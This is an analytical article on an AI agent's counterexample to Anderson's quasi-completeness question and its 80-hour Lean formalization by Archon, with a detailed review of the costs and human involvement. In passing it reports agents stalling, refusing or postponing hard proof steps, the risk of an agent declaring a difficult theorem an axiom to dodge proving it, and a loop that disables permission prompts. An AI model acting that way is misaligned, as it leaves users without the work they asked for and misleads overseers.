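Jensen builds the UFD step by step inside $T$, starting from a small subring with unique factorization. Whenever a prime ideal outside the prescribed fiber contains no non-zero element of the subring, Jensen adds an element of that ideal, chosen so that factorization remains unique. Other steps add the elements needed to make $T$ the completion. Since $T$ has uncountably many prime ideals, the construction must continue beyond every countable stage. The argument proves that suitable elements exist without specifying them, so it gives no formula for the elements of $A$.

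### Why the ring answers Anderson's question

The proof that $A$ is weakly quasi-complete uses Proposition 1 of Farley: a Noetherian local domain $R$ is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every non-zero prime ideal of its completion contains a non-zero element of $R$.

One direction of this criterion explains the earlier example with $e^X$. Suppose a non-zero prime ideal $P$ of the completion contains no element of $R$ except zero. For each $n$, let $I_n$ consist of the elements of $R$ that differ from a member of $P$ by an element of the $n$-th power of the completion's largest ideal. These ideals shrink to zero, because an element in all of them lies in $P$ and is therefore zero. But they do not become small, because $R$ contains elements arbitrarily close to any non-zero member of $P$. If $P$ consists of the multiples of $Y - (e^X - 1)$, these are exactly the ideals of the earlier example,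 and the polynomials $Y - X - X^2/2 - \dots$ are the approximations to $Y - (e^X - 1)$. The proof of the other direction starts with ideals that shrink to zero without becoming small and takes a limit of their elements to find a non-zero prime ideal that contains no element of $R$ except zero.

Jensen's theorem guarantees that the completion of $A$ has no such prime ideal except zero itself, so $A$ is weakly quasi-complete.

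It remains to find a quotient of $A$ that fails. The ideal $Q$ is not zero, so it contains non-zero elements of $A$. These elements, together with zero, form a prime ideal of height one in $A$, and in a UFD every such ideal consists of the multiples of a single prime element. Call this element $a$:

$$Q \cap A = aA .$$

The multiples of $a$ in $T$ form an ideal $aT$ inside $Q$. This ideal is not all of $Q$, because $Q$ is not principal. Zero is the only prime ideal strictly inside $Q$, so $aT$ is not prime and $T/aT$ is not a domain.

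The ring $A/aA$ is a one-dimensional domain because $a$ is prime in $A$. Its completion $T/aT$ is not a domain, so $A/aA$ is not weakly quasi-complete by Anderson's criterion. Therefore $A$ is not quasi-complete by Anderson's quotient test.

On the cone, the equation $a = 0$ describes the line $Q$ together with either another curve or a second copy of $Q$. Power series in $T$ can separate these parts, but elements of $A$ cannot. The self-crossing curve $y^2 = x^2(1+x)$ behaves the same way.

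| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| A ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete is not quasi-complete | Anderson, quoted in the problem statement |
| $T$ satisfies the conditions for the construction, and $Q$ is not principal | Rethlas, with standard arguments |
| The ring $A$ exists | Jensen |
| $A$ is weakly quasi-complete | Rethlas, from the criterion of Farley |
| $aT$ is not prime, so the completion of $A/aA$ is not a domain | Rethlas, with standard arguments |
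| $A/aA$ is not weakly quasi-complete | Rethlas, from Anderson's criterion, quoted in the problem statement |

The new parts are the choice of $T$ and $Q$ and the way the cited theorems fit together. The steps Rethlas supplied are routine for a commutative algebraist, and the cone is a textbook example of a ring without unique factorization. The hard part was realizing that Jensen's theorem would help.

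In version 1, the team writes that the theorem is "very challenging to uncover without domain expertise". The two articles' keywords support this. Farley's keywords include "quasi-completeness" and "completion" but not "formal fiber", one of Jensen's three keywords. Someone searching for the term "quasi-completeness" could easily have missed Jensen's article.

But the team exaggerates when it writes, in the conclusion of version 1, that such a combination would typically require "collaboration between experts from different fields". Both articles are in commutative algebra and concern completions of local rings. A specialist in formal fibers would probably have recognized the criterion as a statement about generic formal fibers and known where to look.

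### GPT-5.4 Pro's counterexample

The answer from GPT-5.4 Pro, which the team printed in the later version of the preprint, is easier to write down. Fix a prime number $p$, and let $k$ be the field of fractions of polynomials in infinitely many variables $u_1, u_2, \dots$, with coefficients that are whole numbers modulo $p$. Write $k^p$ for the set of $p$-th powers in $k$. Nagata's ring is

$$N = k^p[[X,Y]][k].$$

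It consists of the power series in $X$ and $Y$ whose coefficients can all be built from $p$-th powers and finitely many of the $u_i$. Its completion consists of all power series in $X$ and $Y$ with coefficients in $k$.

Arithmetic modulo $p$ makes a construction like Jensen's unnecessary here. Because $(f+g)^p = f^p + g^p$, the $p$-th power of a series has only $p$-th powers as coefficients and therefore lies in $N$. If $f$ is a non-zero member of a prime ideal of the completion, then $f^p$ is a non-zero member of the same ideal and lies in $N$. So $N$ is weakly quasi-complete.

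For the quotient, GPT-5.4 Pro used the series

$$w = Y - (u_1X + u_2X^2 + u_3X^3 + \dots).$$

The element $w$ involves all of the $u_i$, so it does not lie in $N$, but $a = w^p$ does. GPT-5.4 Pro proved that the only multiples of $w$ in $N$ are the multiples of $a$. In the completion of $N/aN$, the multiples of $w$ therefore form a non-zero prime ideal that contains no element of $N/aN$ except zero, so $N/aN$ is not weakly quasi-complete. As in Rethlas's proof, the counterexample comes from an element that is prime in the smaller ring but not in the completion.

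The team writes in the later version that both proofs use Farley's result, but GPT-5.4 Pro proved its own form of the criterion without citing Farley. It also stated the criterion for all Noetherian local rings instead of only for domains, which makes it false. The criterion fails for the ring of all $s + t\varepsilon$ from Plan A. Every prime ideal of that ring's completion contains $\varepsilon$, a non-zero element of the ring, so the criterion would make the ring weakly quasi-complete, which it is not. This error doesn't affect the counterexample, because $N$ and $N/aN$ are both domains.

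As far as the team knows, Rethlas's ring is new. Nagata's had been in print for decades as a step towards another counterexample, but apparently no one had connected it to Anderson's question. Nagata's ring is explicit, while Rethlas's depends heavily on the axiom of choice, which lets one make infinitely many choices without a rule for making them.

Each ring also shows something the other does not. Nagata's is a regular local ring, the algebraic counterpart of a smooth point, so even very well-behaved rings can be weakly quasi-complete without being quasi-complete. Rethlas's ring contains the rational numbers and doesn't use arithmetic modulo $p$, so the failure is not limited to rings that do.

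GPT-5.4 Pro's success without Matlas weakens the team's view, in the conclusion of version 1, that Rethlas's success is "largely attributed to Matlas". GPT-5.4 Pro still had to recall or look up Nagata's ring, which suggests that knowing relevant older work mattered more than the tool used to find it. But this is a single comparison, and either system might have taken a different route or failed on another attempt. Repeated runs of Rethlas with and without Matlas would be a better test.

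### The proof after human editing

The team reports no human action during Rethlas's run. In its account, the agent wrote the queries, drafted and abandoned the plans, and chose $T$. People edited the proof afterwards. Version 1 describes the text in Appendix A as Rethlas's proof, "refactored by human authors solely to improve exposition and clarity", with its logical content unchanged.

The raw output, which the team also published, supports this. Both texts use the same $T$, the same $Q$ and the same cited results, and many sentences are identical. Rethlas put the reduction to a bad quotient at the end, where it completes the proof, and the editors moved it to the beginning so that readers know what the construction is for. They also added definitions, briefly explained why each property of $T$ matters, split Rethlas's last lemma into two labelled conditions, and replaced references to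 "the problem statement itself" with references to Anderson's article. Rethlas had quoted Jensen's corollary almost word for word, with all its conditions, so the editors did not have to repair this central citation.

Rethlas correctly wrote that there are as many power series over the complex numbers as there are complex numbers. In a later retelling, Jiang and colleagues wrongly generalized this to say that a power series ring in finitely many variables over any uncountable field has the same size as the field. This fails, for instance, for a field of size $\aleph_\omega$, the first infinite size above $\aleph_0$, $\aleph_1$, $\aleph_2$ and so on. The error doesn't affect the counterexample, which uses only the complex numbers.

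The names in the Lean code suggest that Archon worked from Rethlas's own file rather than the edited text, in which case the editing did not help the agents. Rethlas labelled its lemma about the existence of $A$ "jensen_special_case". The corresponding theorem in Archon's code has the same name, which does not appear in the edited proof as printed.

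## How the proof was turned into Lean code

Rethlas's output was a text file with three lemmas, a main theorem and their proofs. Like a mathematician, it cited theorems by Anderson, Farley and Jensen without proving them. Lean requires a formal proof of each cited theorem, so Archon had to prove those too, along with everything that Rethlas and the cited articles had left to the reader.

### How Archon works

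Archon runs on Anthropic's Claude, inside the company's programming agent Claude Code, whereas Rethlas runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The public documentation of a later release, frenzymath's *Archon*, lists the model as Claude Opus 4.6. As with Rethlas, the team contributed the instructions, the tools and the division of labour among several agents.

The work has three phases. In the first, scaffolding, a Lean Agent reads the informal proof, divides it among several files, and writes out the definitions and theorems in Lean without their proofs. Where a proof should be, it puts the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder. In simplified form, one such entry looks like this:

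```
theorem T_isDomain : IsDomain T := by
  sorry
```

The entry states that Rethlas's ring $T$ is a domain but leaves this as a proof obligation, a statement that still needs a proof. One sentence of ordinary mathematics can produce several obligations. For example, Rethlas wrote in one line that $T$ is a complete two-dimensional Cohen–Macaulay local domain. Archon's code has separate theorems to prove that $T$ is a domain, local, Noetherian, complete, of dimension two and of depth at least two.

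In the second phase, proving, the Lean Agent tries to replace each "sorry" with a proof. The computer checks each attempt and reports where it fails, so the agent gets feedback without anyone reading the code. When the Lean Agent gets stuck, it sends a report to a Plan Agent, which reconsiders the strategy and returns a revised task. Several Lean Agents can work at the same time on proofs that do not depend on one another.

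The team separated planning from proving because a single agent tended to give up. During long sessions, the agent's context, the text a language model works from, filled up with failed attempts and discouraging notes about the remaining steps, and the agent became less likely to persist with hard ones. The Plan Agent starts with a fresh context, and the Lean Agent gets a narrow task instead of the whole history.

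The team describes the link between accumulated failures and giving up as a correlation. Hard steps could cause both, since they produce more failures and leave fewer approaches to try. But the team reports that in trials on Problems 4 and 6 of the First Proof test, stalls and refusals largely disappeared once it had split the roles. In an ordinary project, a supervisor or colleague would read the failed attempts and suggest what to try next. The Plan Agent does that job, which is one reason Archon can run for days without a person.

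On larger projects, agents also forgot what earlier sessions had tried, repeated failed approaches, and had difficulty finding things in a growing collection of reference texts. For the Anderson project, the team shortened the sessions, had each agent log a summary, and added a Review Agent that compares the summaries of recent sessions. A single session without progress means little, so the comparison helps show when work has stalled at the same step across several sessions. The Review Agent doesn't edit the code and passes its findings to the Plan Agent. The team notes that its reports also give human experts a clearer view of progress, so people could follow the work and intervene if they chose to.

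LeanSearch matters most when Archon decides what it has to write. Mathlib contains more than 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions, and an agent that overlooks an existing theorem may spend hours proving it again. LeanSearch finds entries from loosely worded queries, and the team improved its accuracy for Archon. Archon also uses unsuccessful searches to identify what it has to build itself.

If the informal proof skips something the Lean Agent cannot work out, the agent can ask an informal agent for a proof sketch or another approach. This is usually a short call to Google's model Gemini, but Archon can start Rethlas for a serious obstacle. The released version of Archon has only a single call to an outside model. According to frenzymath, this causes no obvious drop in performance, probably because Claude Code checks and refines the sketches it receives.

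In the last phase, verification and polish, Archon confirms that the whole project compiles and no "sorry" remains. It also looks for added axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Without this check, an agent could avoid proving a difficult theorem by declaring it an axiom. Archon then shortens proofs and extracts lemmas that other parts of the project can use. The team ran a separate tool, Comparator, to check the finished theorem against a short specification that a person had reviewed.

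### Size and running time

The finished project has 19,448 lines of Lean in 42 files. About 15,000 of those lines formalize Jensen's construction, which Rethlas's file covers with one citation. Archon did not have to formalize all of Jensen's corollary, which covers many rings and prime ideals. Its final theorem about the construction applies it only to $T$.

The code contains results from six outside papers. Anderson and Farley supply the tests for the two kinds of quasi-completeness, and Jensen's construction builds on earlier work by Heitmann and Loepp. The sixth result, Chevalley's theorem that complete rings are quasi-complete, is background to Anderson's question, and the counterexample does not need it. Most of the project therefore formalizes published mathematics, and only a small part is Rethlas's own contribution.

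Archon took about 80 hours of agent runtime to formalize the proof in Lean, writing roughly 240 lines an hour, within a project that lasted one week. Rethlas had already found the proof in 45 minutes, so formalizing it took about a hundred times as long as finding it.

The 80 hours refer to the formalization, as Vozpopuli's *Chinese AI is no longer just answering prompts* (2026) correctly reports. AcademicJobs, a website about university careers, instead writes that the two agents operated for about 80 hours to disprove the conjecture. The figure is somewhat uncertain because the team does not explain how it counted agents that ran in parallel. If it added their hours together, the formalization took less than 80 hours by the clock.

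The project was large for April 2026, but AI formalization has grown quickly since. In August, Claude agents at Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, writing about 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal.

### What the run cost

The team paid for Claude through three Claude Code Max subscriptions at \$200 a month each, and used about 70% of each subscription's weekly allowance during the project.

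| Way of counting | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A month's fees for three accounts | 3 × \$200 | \$600 |
| The part of the allowance that the run used | 3 × 70% of about \$46 a week | About \$97 |
| The price of the same work without a subscription | 80 hours at \$24 to \$25 an hour | About \$1,900 to \$2,000 |

The last row is an estimate based on Archon's two First Proof runs. At the prices Anthropic charges for individual calls to the model, one run cost about \$1,200 for 50 hours and the other about \$750 for 30 hours. The nearly equal hourly rates make the estimate more credible, but it assumes that Archon used the model as intensively on Anderson's problem as in those runs.

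A different figure, \$1,400, also circulates. AcademicJobs calls it the cost of "API usage", meaning payment per call, but labels it "Claude Code Max", the name of the subscription, in a table. The site cites no source, and none of the calculations above gives \$1,400. The figure does not seem to come from version 1 of the preprint either. Vozpopuli reported the three subscriptions and the 70% on 21 April, before the later version appeared, so version 1 evidently described the cost in the same way.

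The subscriptions cover only Claude. The team gives no cost for Rethlas's search, for any calls to Gemini, or for the time of the people who set up the project.

### The paywalled articles and the prepared references

In the later version of the preprint, the team writes that the "only human intervention" in the formalization was downloading the paywalled PDFs that Archon could not retrieve and putting them in the project's reference folder. Archon then extracted the text and organized it into files for its own use.

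The same version's section on Archon's design describes a larger human role. At the start of a project, "human experts prepare paper references" with the agent's help, and the agent adds others that it finds. People can also adapt Archon's prompts and skills to each project. In the team's experiments, telling the Plan Agent to follow the steps in the informal references, when these were "deemed trustworthy", greatly reduced the time Archon spent on unpromising alternatives.

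One passage describes how people set up a project and the other lists what a person did for Archon in a particular run, so they mostly cover different work. Intervention here doesn't include preparation before a run, so the team's statement would not be false just because an expert had prepared the folder and written the prompts.

However, filling the reference folder is part of the preparation in one passage and the intervention in the other, and the team does not say when the downloads happened. The remark that Archon could not retrieve the files suggests that it had already tried, so at least some of the downloads probably came after it had started. If the team also meant to count help from before the start, its list is incomplete, because it leaves out any other references and instructions that people prepared.

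Choosing the papers could have involved mathematical judgment even if downloading them did not, since someone who knows which articles matter can save an agent a long search. But the folder's contents support the team's account. It contains texts for the six papers whose results appear in the code. Rethlas's file cites Anderson, Farley and Jensen, and its problem statement also refers to Chevalley. Jensen's article cites Heitmann and Loepp, whose methods it builds on. A person, or Archon itself, could have compiled the whole list by following citations.

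The downloads may still have been essential. The team does not name the paywalled files, but Jensen's article, published in a commercial journal, is a likely candidate. About 15,000 lines of the code depend on the construction in that article. Without the text, Archon would have had to reconstruct the argument from other papers or find a different proof.

The instruction to follow trustworthy references is harder to classify because it depends on who decides which references to trust. In its general form it would suit almost any formalization project with a good source, so it is equipment, like the skills of Rethlas. If the Plan Agent decides, people have supplied only this general rule, but if a mathematician marks certain proofs as reliable for this project, the agent receives a judgment about its particular problem. The team does not say who decided, or whether the instruction was in effect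 during the Anderson run.

The later release lets people guide Archon while it works. They can leave a message for the Plan Agent in a hints file, which the agent reads once and clears, or write comments for the Lean Agent next to a proof. frenzymath describes Archon as fully autonomous but encourages users to guide it, and advises them to supply papers and proof outlines because these noticeably improve the result. The team's statement rules out such guidance during the work on Anderson's problem, and Archon's session logs would be the natural place to confirm this.

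The most reasonable reading is that people set up the project but gave Archon no mathematical help once it was running. The word "only" is accurate if it refers to the run, but not if it refers to all the human work behind the formalization.

### Gaps in the informal proof

During the run, Archon repeatedly had to supply arguments that Rethlas had left out. For example, Rethlas used the substitution $x = uv$, $y = u^2$, $z = v^2$ to identify $T$ with the power series in $u^2$, $uv$ and $v^2$. The substitution clearly produces all of these series, but Rethlas did not show that it is injective, meaning that different elements of $T$ always produce different series.

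A mathematician can fill this gap in a few lines. In $T$, one can replace $x^2$ by $yz$ wherever it occurs, so every element has the form $a(y,z) + x\,b(y,z)$ for some power series $a$ and $b$. The substitution turns it into

$$a(u^2,v^2) + uv\,b(u^2,v^2).$$

The first part contains only even powers of $u$ and $v$, and the second only odd powers, so no term in one can cancel a term in the other. The sum is therefore zero only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

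Archon took a more laborious route to show that a power series in $x$, $y$ and $z$ that becomes zero under the substitution is a multiple of $x^2 - yz$. It defined the other factor coefficient by coefficient, then checked term by term that the product matched the original series. According to the team, Archon consulted no outside reference for this.

The second gap was the claim that $T$ has as many elements as there are complex numbers. Over a field with $\kappa$ elements there are $\kappa^{\aleph_0}$ power series, where $\aleph_0$ is the size of the set of whole numbers, and this can be larger than $\kappa$. For the complex numbers it is not, because their number is $2^{\aleph_0}$:

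$$\left(2^{\aleph_0}\right)^{\aleph_0} = 2^{\aleph_0\cdot\aleph_0} = 2^{\aleph_0}.$$

Mathlib already had a lemma for this calculation, so Archon had to detect that the general rule fails and find the special case that holds.

In the later version, the team praises Archon for filling these "non-trivial gaps", but its account of Rethlas's search describes the same examples as details that a human mathematician would consider "negligible". Both descriptions are partly right, because a journal referee would not object to the omissions, but a person would have to fill them in an ordinary formalization project. Archon saved human labour by filling them but did not add much to the mathematics.

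### An error in the transfinite construction

Archon had more serious trouble with Jensen's construction. The chain of growing subrings $R_\alpha$ that lead to $A$ is too long to index with whole numbers, so the index $\alpha$ is an ordinal. The ordinals continue the sequence 0, 1, 2, ... past infinity. At most stages, the construction adds elements to the previous subring. A limit stage, such as the first one after all the whole numbers, has no stage immediately before it, so the construction takes the union of all the earlier subrings.

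The published articles define the subrings recursively and take unions at the limits, but leave out much of the bookkeeping. Archon had to specify which data each stage carries and prove that every stage preserves unique factorization and the other necessary properties.

It first tried to avoid the recursion with Zorn's lemma. This theorem guarantees that a collection of objects has a maximal one, which no other object in the collection extends, if every chain of ever larger objects has an upper bound in the collection. Zorn's lemma often replaces a long construction with a short argument, but it gives no information about the intermediate stages, which Jensen's argument requires. Each step adds an element of $T$ that avoids certain bad choices, whose number depends on the size of the current subring. A suitable element is sure to exist only while the subring has fewer elements than the set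 of complex numbers, whose size mathematicians call the continuum.

Archon also assumed that any set smaller than the continuum is countable, meaning that its elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is the continuum hypothesis, and Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. An argument that relied on it would have settled Anderson's question only under an extra assumption.

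The two mistakes caused later steps to fail. Archon could not prove the bounds on the size of the subrings, and properties that should have survived the limit stages did not. According to the team, Archon traced these failures to Zorn's lemma and the assumption about countable sets without human guidance. Over several sessions, it then replaced the argument with an explicit recursion and rewrote files that depended on it. The new version keeps the size of each subring within the bound

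$$\max\big(\aleph_0,\ |\{\gamma : \gamma \le \alpha\}|\big),$$

which is the number of stages up to $\alpha$, or $\aleph_0$ if that number is finite. If the stages are arranged so that each has fewer than a continuum of predecessors, every subring along the way is small enough for the next choice.

This episode is the best evidence that Archon can manage a long project by itself. The wrong approach affected many files, and a human supervisor would have been tempted to step in. But Archon had help from Lean, which rejected steps that did not follow. Lean's error messages show where a proof fails but not which earlier decision caused the failure, so Archon still had to find the cause. The articles in its folder also contained the correct method, which Archon had departed from and returned to when it made the correction.

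### A proof without Krull domains

On another lemma, Archon departed from its sources and was right to do so. The lemma, from Heitmann's work, deals with a difficulty in making $T$ the completion of $A$. Suppose that $R$ is one of the subrings, that $y_1$ and $y_2$ are elements of $R$ with no common prime factor, and that some element $c$ of $R$ can be written in $T$ as

$$c = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 .$$

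The final ring $A$ must contain coefficients that make such an equation possible, so the construction has to add suitable $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it simply adds both to $R$, unique factorization may fail. Heitmann's lemma uses the intersection of two larger rings instead:

$$R[x_1, y_2^{-1}] \cap R[x_2, y_1^{-1}] .$$

The first ring contains $x_1$ and allows division by $y_2$, so it also contains $x_2 = (c - x_1y_1)/y_2$. The second ring contains both elements by the same reasoning. Both therefore lie in the intersection, which has unique factorization by the lemma.

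Heitmann proved this using Krull domains. In a Krull domain, each non-zero element has a list of exponents like those in a prime factorization, with only finitely many of them non-zero, even if the element does not factor uniquely. Mathlib had no definition of Krull domains, so Archon would have had to write a lot of general theory before it could follow the proof.

Archon used a criterion of Irving Kaplansky instead of following Heitmann. By this criterion, a domain has unique factorization exactly when every non-zero prime ideal contains a prime element. None of the papers in the reference folder mentions this route. The code is in a folder still called "KrullDomain", so Archon may have planned to follow Heitmann at first.

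Archon's achievement here was to choose a proof that suited Mathlib, a decision that normally requires someone who knows both the library and the algebra. It did not discover any new mathematics, as Kaplansky's criterion is a standard textbook theorem. Archon made a similar choice in the trial on First Proof's Problem 4. Mathlib lacked the residue theorem, which evaluates integrals around closed curves, so Archon instead used the Euler–Jacobi formula, an algebraic identity about the roots of a polynomial.

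### Delays and verbose code

Splitting planning from proving reduced Archon's tendency to avoid hard steps but did not remove it. Archon was less effective when a step required a lot of material that Mathlib lacked and no shortcut was available. It sometimes postponed such a step or searched loosely related material before trying it directly. It eventually completed every obligation in the team's experiments, but the team worries that the delays could add up in much larger projects.

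The team found that an instruction to persist with a particular obligation noticeably speeds up the work. In version 1, the team writes that the most effective help comes from a formalization expert who judges, case by case, which proof is easiest to carry out with Mathlib. Archon made this judgment by itself when it chose Kaplansky's criterion. The team also tested how much time a mathematician's written proof plan for that lemma saved Archon.

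The finished code is verbose. Archon tends to follow an informal argument sentence by sentence and record each intermediate claim, so a single proof can run to hundreds of lines, longer than an experienced Lean user would write. When it moves part of a long proof into a separate lemma, it usually states only the particular claim it needs rather than a more general one that others could use. Its theorem names often depart from Mathlib's conventions.

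This makes the line count a poor measure of how much mathematics the project contains and limits the code's use to others, but it doesn't make the proof less certain. People would have to shorten, generalize and rename much of Archon's version of Jensen's construction before Mathlib could include it, and the team expects that to take considerable effort.

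## What a person's help changed when it was given

### The blueprint test

The team saved a copy of the Anderson project when three proof obligations were left, all of them part of Heitmann's lemma about the intersection of two rings. Archon then continued from that point in two branches. In one branch, a person gave Archon a written proof plan, which the team calls a blueprint, and told it to use the plan as a reference. In the other, Archon continued without help.

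| Branch | Sessions | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| With the blueprint | 1 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| Without it | 2 | 3 hours 43 minutes |

The unaided branch took 223 minutes, about 70% longer than the 132 minutes with the blueprint. But it finished, and one run is enough to show that Archon could complete this step alone. The blueprint saved 91 minutes, about 2% of the 80 hours the whole formalization took.

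Archon saved this time without following the blueprint's main advice. The plan used Krull domains, as Heitmann's own proof does. Archon was already working with Kaplansky's criterion, kept to it, and took from the blueprint only intermediate facts that suited both approaches. The team does not list these facts, but two of the blueprint's steps are good candidates. Write

$$B_1 = R[x_1, y_2^{-1}], \qquad B_2 = R[x_2, y_1^{-1}], \qquad B = B_1 \cap B_2 .$$

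The first of these steps shows that every prime factor $p$ of $y_1$ in $R$ is still prime in $B$. Division by $p$ is always possible in $B_2$, so $p$ divides an element of $B$ exactly when it does so in $B_1$, where $p$ is prime. The same holds for the factors of $y_2$, with the two rings exchanged. The second step shows that the difference between the rings disappears once division by both $y_1$ and $y_2$ is possible:

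$$B[(y_1y_2)^{-1}] = R[x_1, (y_1y_2)^{-1}] .$$

The ring on the right has unique factorization because $R[x_1]$ does.

Together, these steps supply the prime elements that Kaplansky's criterion requires, without needing the theory of Krull domains. A prime ideal of $B$ that contains $y_1y_2$ also contains a prime factor of $y_1y_2$. For any other non-zero prime ideal, the second step provides a prime element of the larger ring, and removing its factors of $y_1$ and $y_2$ gives a prime element of $B$ that lies in the ideal.

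Archon also avoided a mistake in the blueprint by keeping to its own approach. The blueprint's author suggested defining a Krull domain in Lean as a ring that equals the intersection of all the valuation rings containing it in its field of fractions. (In a valuation ring, one of any two elements always divides the other.) This condition describes integrally closed domains, a larger class. For example, the ring of all algebraic integers satisfies it but isn't a Krull domain, because 2 splits there into $\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}$ and each factor splits again, without end. The later steps of the blueprint depend on finite lists of exponents, which this definition doesn't guarantee. If Archon had followed the blueprint exactly, it would have had to find the mistake and repair the definition first.

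In this test, help probably sped up a task Archon could finish alone. That conclusion relies partly on common sense, because the team ran each branch only once. If the blueprint had made no difference, the branch that received it would still have had an even chance of finishing first. The size of the gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much Archon's running time varies between identical attempts, and the team reports no repeated runs. With three runs in each branch, all three helped runs would finish before all three unaided ones by chance only one time in twenty.

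The test also came late in the project, so both branches inherited nearly all of the work, including the repaired transfinite construction and a promising approach to the lemma. A mathematician's advice might help far more at the start, or when Archon has no workable idea, and might help less on a routine step.

The comparison also leaves out the time a person spent writing the blueprint, which has seven steps, a supporting lemma and advice on setting up the Lean definitions, roughly a thousand words in all. That could easily have taken longer than the 91 minutes the blueprint saved. The team also concludes that guidance can steer Archon "toward cleaner proof structures", but it gives no measure of cleanliness, and Archon kept its existing proof strategy in this test.

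The team states in an appendix to the later version of the preprint that it did not use the blueprint in the main experiment. Readers cannot confirm this from the finished code alone, because Archon used Kaplansky's criterion in both branches. If the statement is true, the blueprint does not weaken the autonomy claim, and the unaided branch is direct evidence for it.

### Two problems from First Proof

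Before the Anderson project, the team tried Archon on two problems from the First Proof test, and in that work a person did change its approach. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took the questions in *First Proof* from their own research. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the questions were lemmas from their unreleased papers.

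The team chose Problems 4 and 6 because Mathlib covered enough of the background and because it considered them mathematically significant. It does not explain case by case why it left out the other eight. Gaps in Mathlib are a more likely obstacle than a shortage of informal proofs, since formalizing a problem in a field the library barely covers means starting with that field's basic definitions. A shortage of proofs cannot be the main reason, because Google's Aletheia solved six of the eight excluded problems and failed on Problems 4 and 6. The two runs therefore indicate how much help Archon needed on problems that suited it, but they are weak evidence of how much it would need on the rest of the test.

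Archon's two successes are of a different kind from Aletheia's six, because Archon turned OpenAI's informal proofs into Lean and did not have to solve either problem itself. People had also influenced those informal proofs. OpenAI describes "limited human supervision", in which staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. After feedback from experts, they also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. OpenAI does not say which proofs received which treatment. Expanded proofs would be especially useful to Archon, because it would have fewer missing steps to reconstruct.

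First Proof's rules bar human mathematical input, Scientific American reported. One of the organizers, the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams, explained the difficulty with mixed work by asking, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" Archon did not break the rules, because they applied to the answers and not to later formalizations, but Williams's question also applies to its two runs.

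According to the team, a mathematician looked in on the work for about twenty minutes a day. Archon finished Problem 6 without a hint, but it got stuck on one step of Problem 4 until a person intervened.

### "Use Vieta's formulas"

Archon got stuck on a step that needed an argument about where the roots of a polynomial lie. It tried to use Rouché's theorem or a similar result from complex analysis. By Rouché's theorem, if one function is larger in absolute value than another everywhere on a closed curve, adding the second to the first does not change the number of zeros inside the curve. Mathlib had no developed version of this theorem, and Archon pursued this approach for what the team calls a "sustained period" without progress. Then the person supervising the run wrote, "Use Vieta's formulas."

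Vieta's formulas express the coefficients of a polynomial through its roots. For a cubic with roots $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$,

$$(t-r_1)(t-r_2)(t-r_3) = t^3 - e_1t^2 + e_2t - e_3 ,$$

where $e_1$ is the sum of the roots, $e_2$ the sum of their products in pairs, and $e_3$ the product of all three.

A small example, much simpler than the step in Problem 4, shows how such formulas can replace an analytic argument. Take $t^3 - 6t^2 + 11t - 6$ and ask how far from zero its roots can be. With Rouché's theorem, one can draw a circle of radius 8 around zero in the complex plane. On the circle, $t^3$ has absolute value 512, and the remaining terms together have at most 384 + 88 + 6 = 478. Since $t^3$ has all three of its zeros inside the circle, so does the whole polynomial. Vieta's formulas give instead

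$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 + r_3^2 = e_1^2 - 2e_2 = 36 - 22 = 14 .$$

If the roots are known to be real, none of them can be further from zero than $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.7. (They are 1, 2 and 3.) The first argument requires Lean to handle closed curves and the number of zeros inside them, while the second requires only addition and multiplication.

After the hint, Archon recast its own step as an algebraic calculation with the coefficients and completed it within an hour.

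The hint contained no proof and no mathematics that Claude could not have found in an algebra textbook. The person judged that the analytic approach was a poor choice for Lean and that elementary algebra would be enough. That judgment determined how the step was done, although it took only a few seconds to type. The blueprint was several hundred times as long as the hint, but Archon set aside the blueprint's central idea.

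Counting words, messages or minutes can therefore badly understate what a person contributed. A Lean project from March 2026 formalized a theorem from plasma physics over ten days. Its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists 229 human prompts and more than 27,200 turns by AI assistants, so people wrote fewer than 1% of the messages. Yet the page describes the work as semi-autonomous and credits the human with steering the high-level strategy and validating the definitions. Describing the formalization of Problem 4 as 50 hours of AI work and three words of human work would be as misleading as judging the plasma physics project by its message count.

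The hint clearly changed Archon's approach, but it is unknown whether Archon would have failed without it or only taken longer. In version 1 of the preprint, the team writes that Problem 4 "required only a single natural-language hint", but it reports no second branch in which Archon continued alone, as it did for the blueprint. Elsewhere in the same problem, Archon replaced the residue theorem with an algebraic formula by itself, so it might eventually have found an algebraic argument here too. It is also unclear how long Archon had been stuck before it received the hint.

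The team describes this step as the only one in its projects where human mathematical input "redirected Archon's strategy". This is consistent with the blueprint test, in which Archon kept its strategy. But the description does not rule out other mathematical help that sped up the work without redirecting it.

The version of Archon used in these runs also lacked the Review Agent, so one hint in two runs is weak evidence of how many the later system would need.

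### Watching without speaking

A person could write the hint only because someone was following the run. A mathematician also observed the work on Problem 6 but gave no hint. Watching without giving input does not count as intervention, since Archon would have produced the same proof if nobody had been watching.

Having someone watch still affects what can be concluded from a success. An unattended agent that gets stuck keeps using computing time until it recovers or the budget runs out, whereas a supervisor can notice the problem and step in. A supervised run that needed no intervention may simply have been an easy one. The mathematician's twenty minutes a day are also labour, even if spent only reading, so a claim about how much work Archon saves people should include them, though a claim about what it can do alone need not.

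A person can also change the course of a run without giving any mathematical advice. In the later release of Archon, frenzymath provides a dashboard that opens by default and shows the agents' logs, the changes to each file, and which theorems are solved or blocked. Another command, which frenzymath recommends "if a run goes sideways", lets a person discard a bad day's work and start a new branch from any earlier state. A count of hints would not include such interventions, so a full account of human involvement should also list restarts and abandoned branches.

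Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs commands or changes files, but Archon's automated loop switches these requests off so that it can work unattended. Because the agent can then do anything its user account allows, frenzymath advises people to restrict the account and to review the agents' journal after each run. Reviewing the journal does not change the proof.

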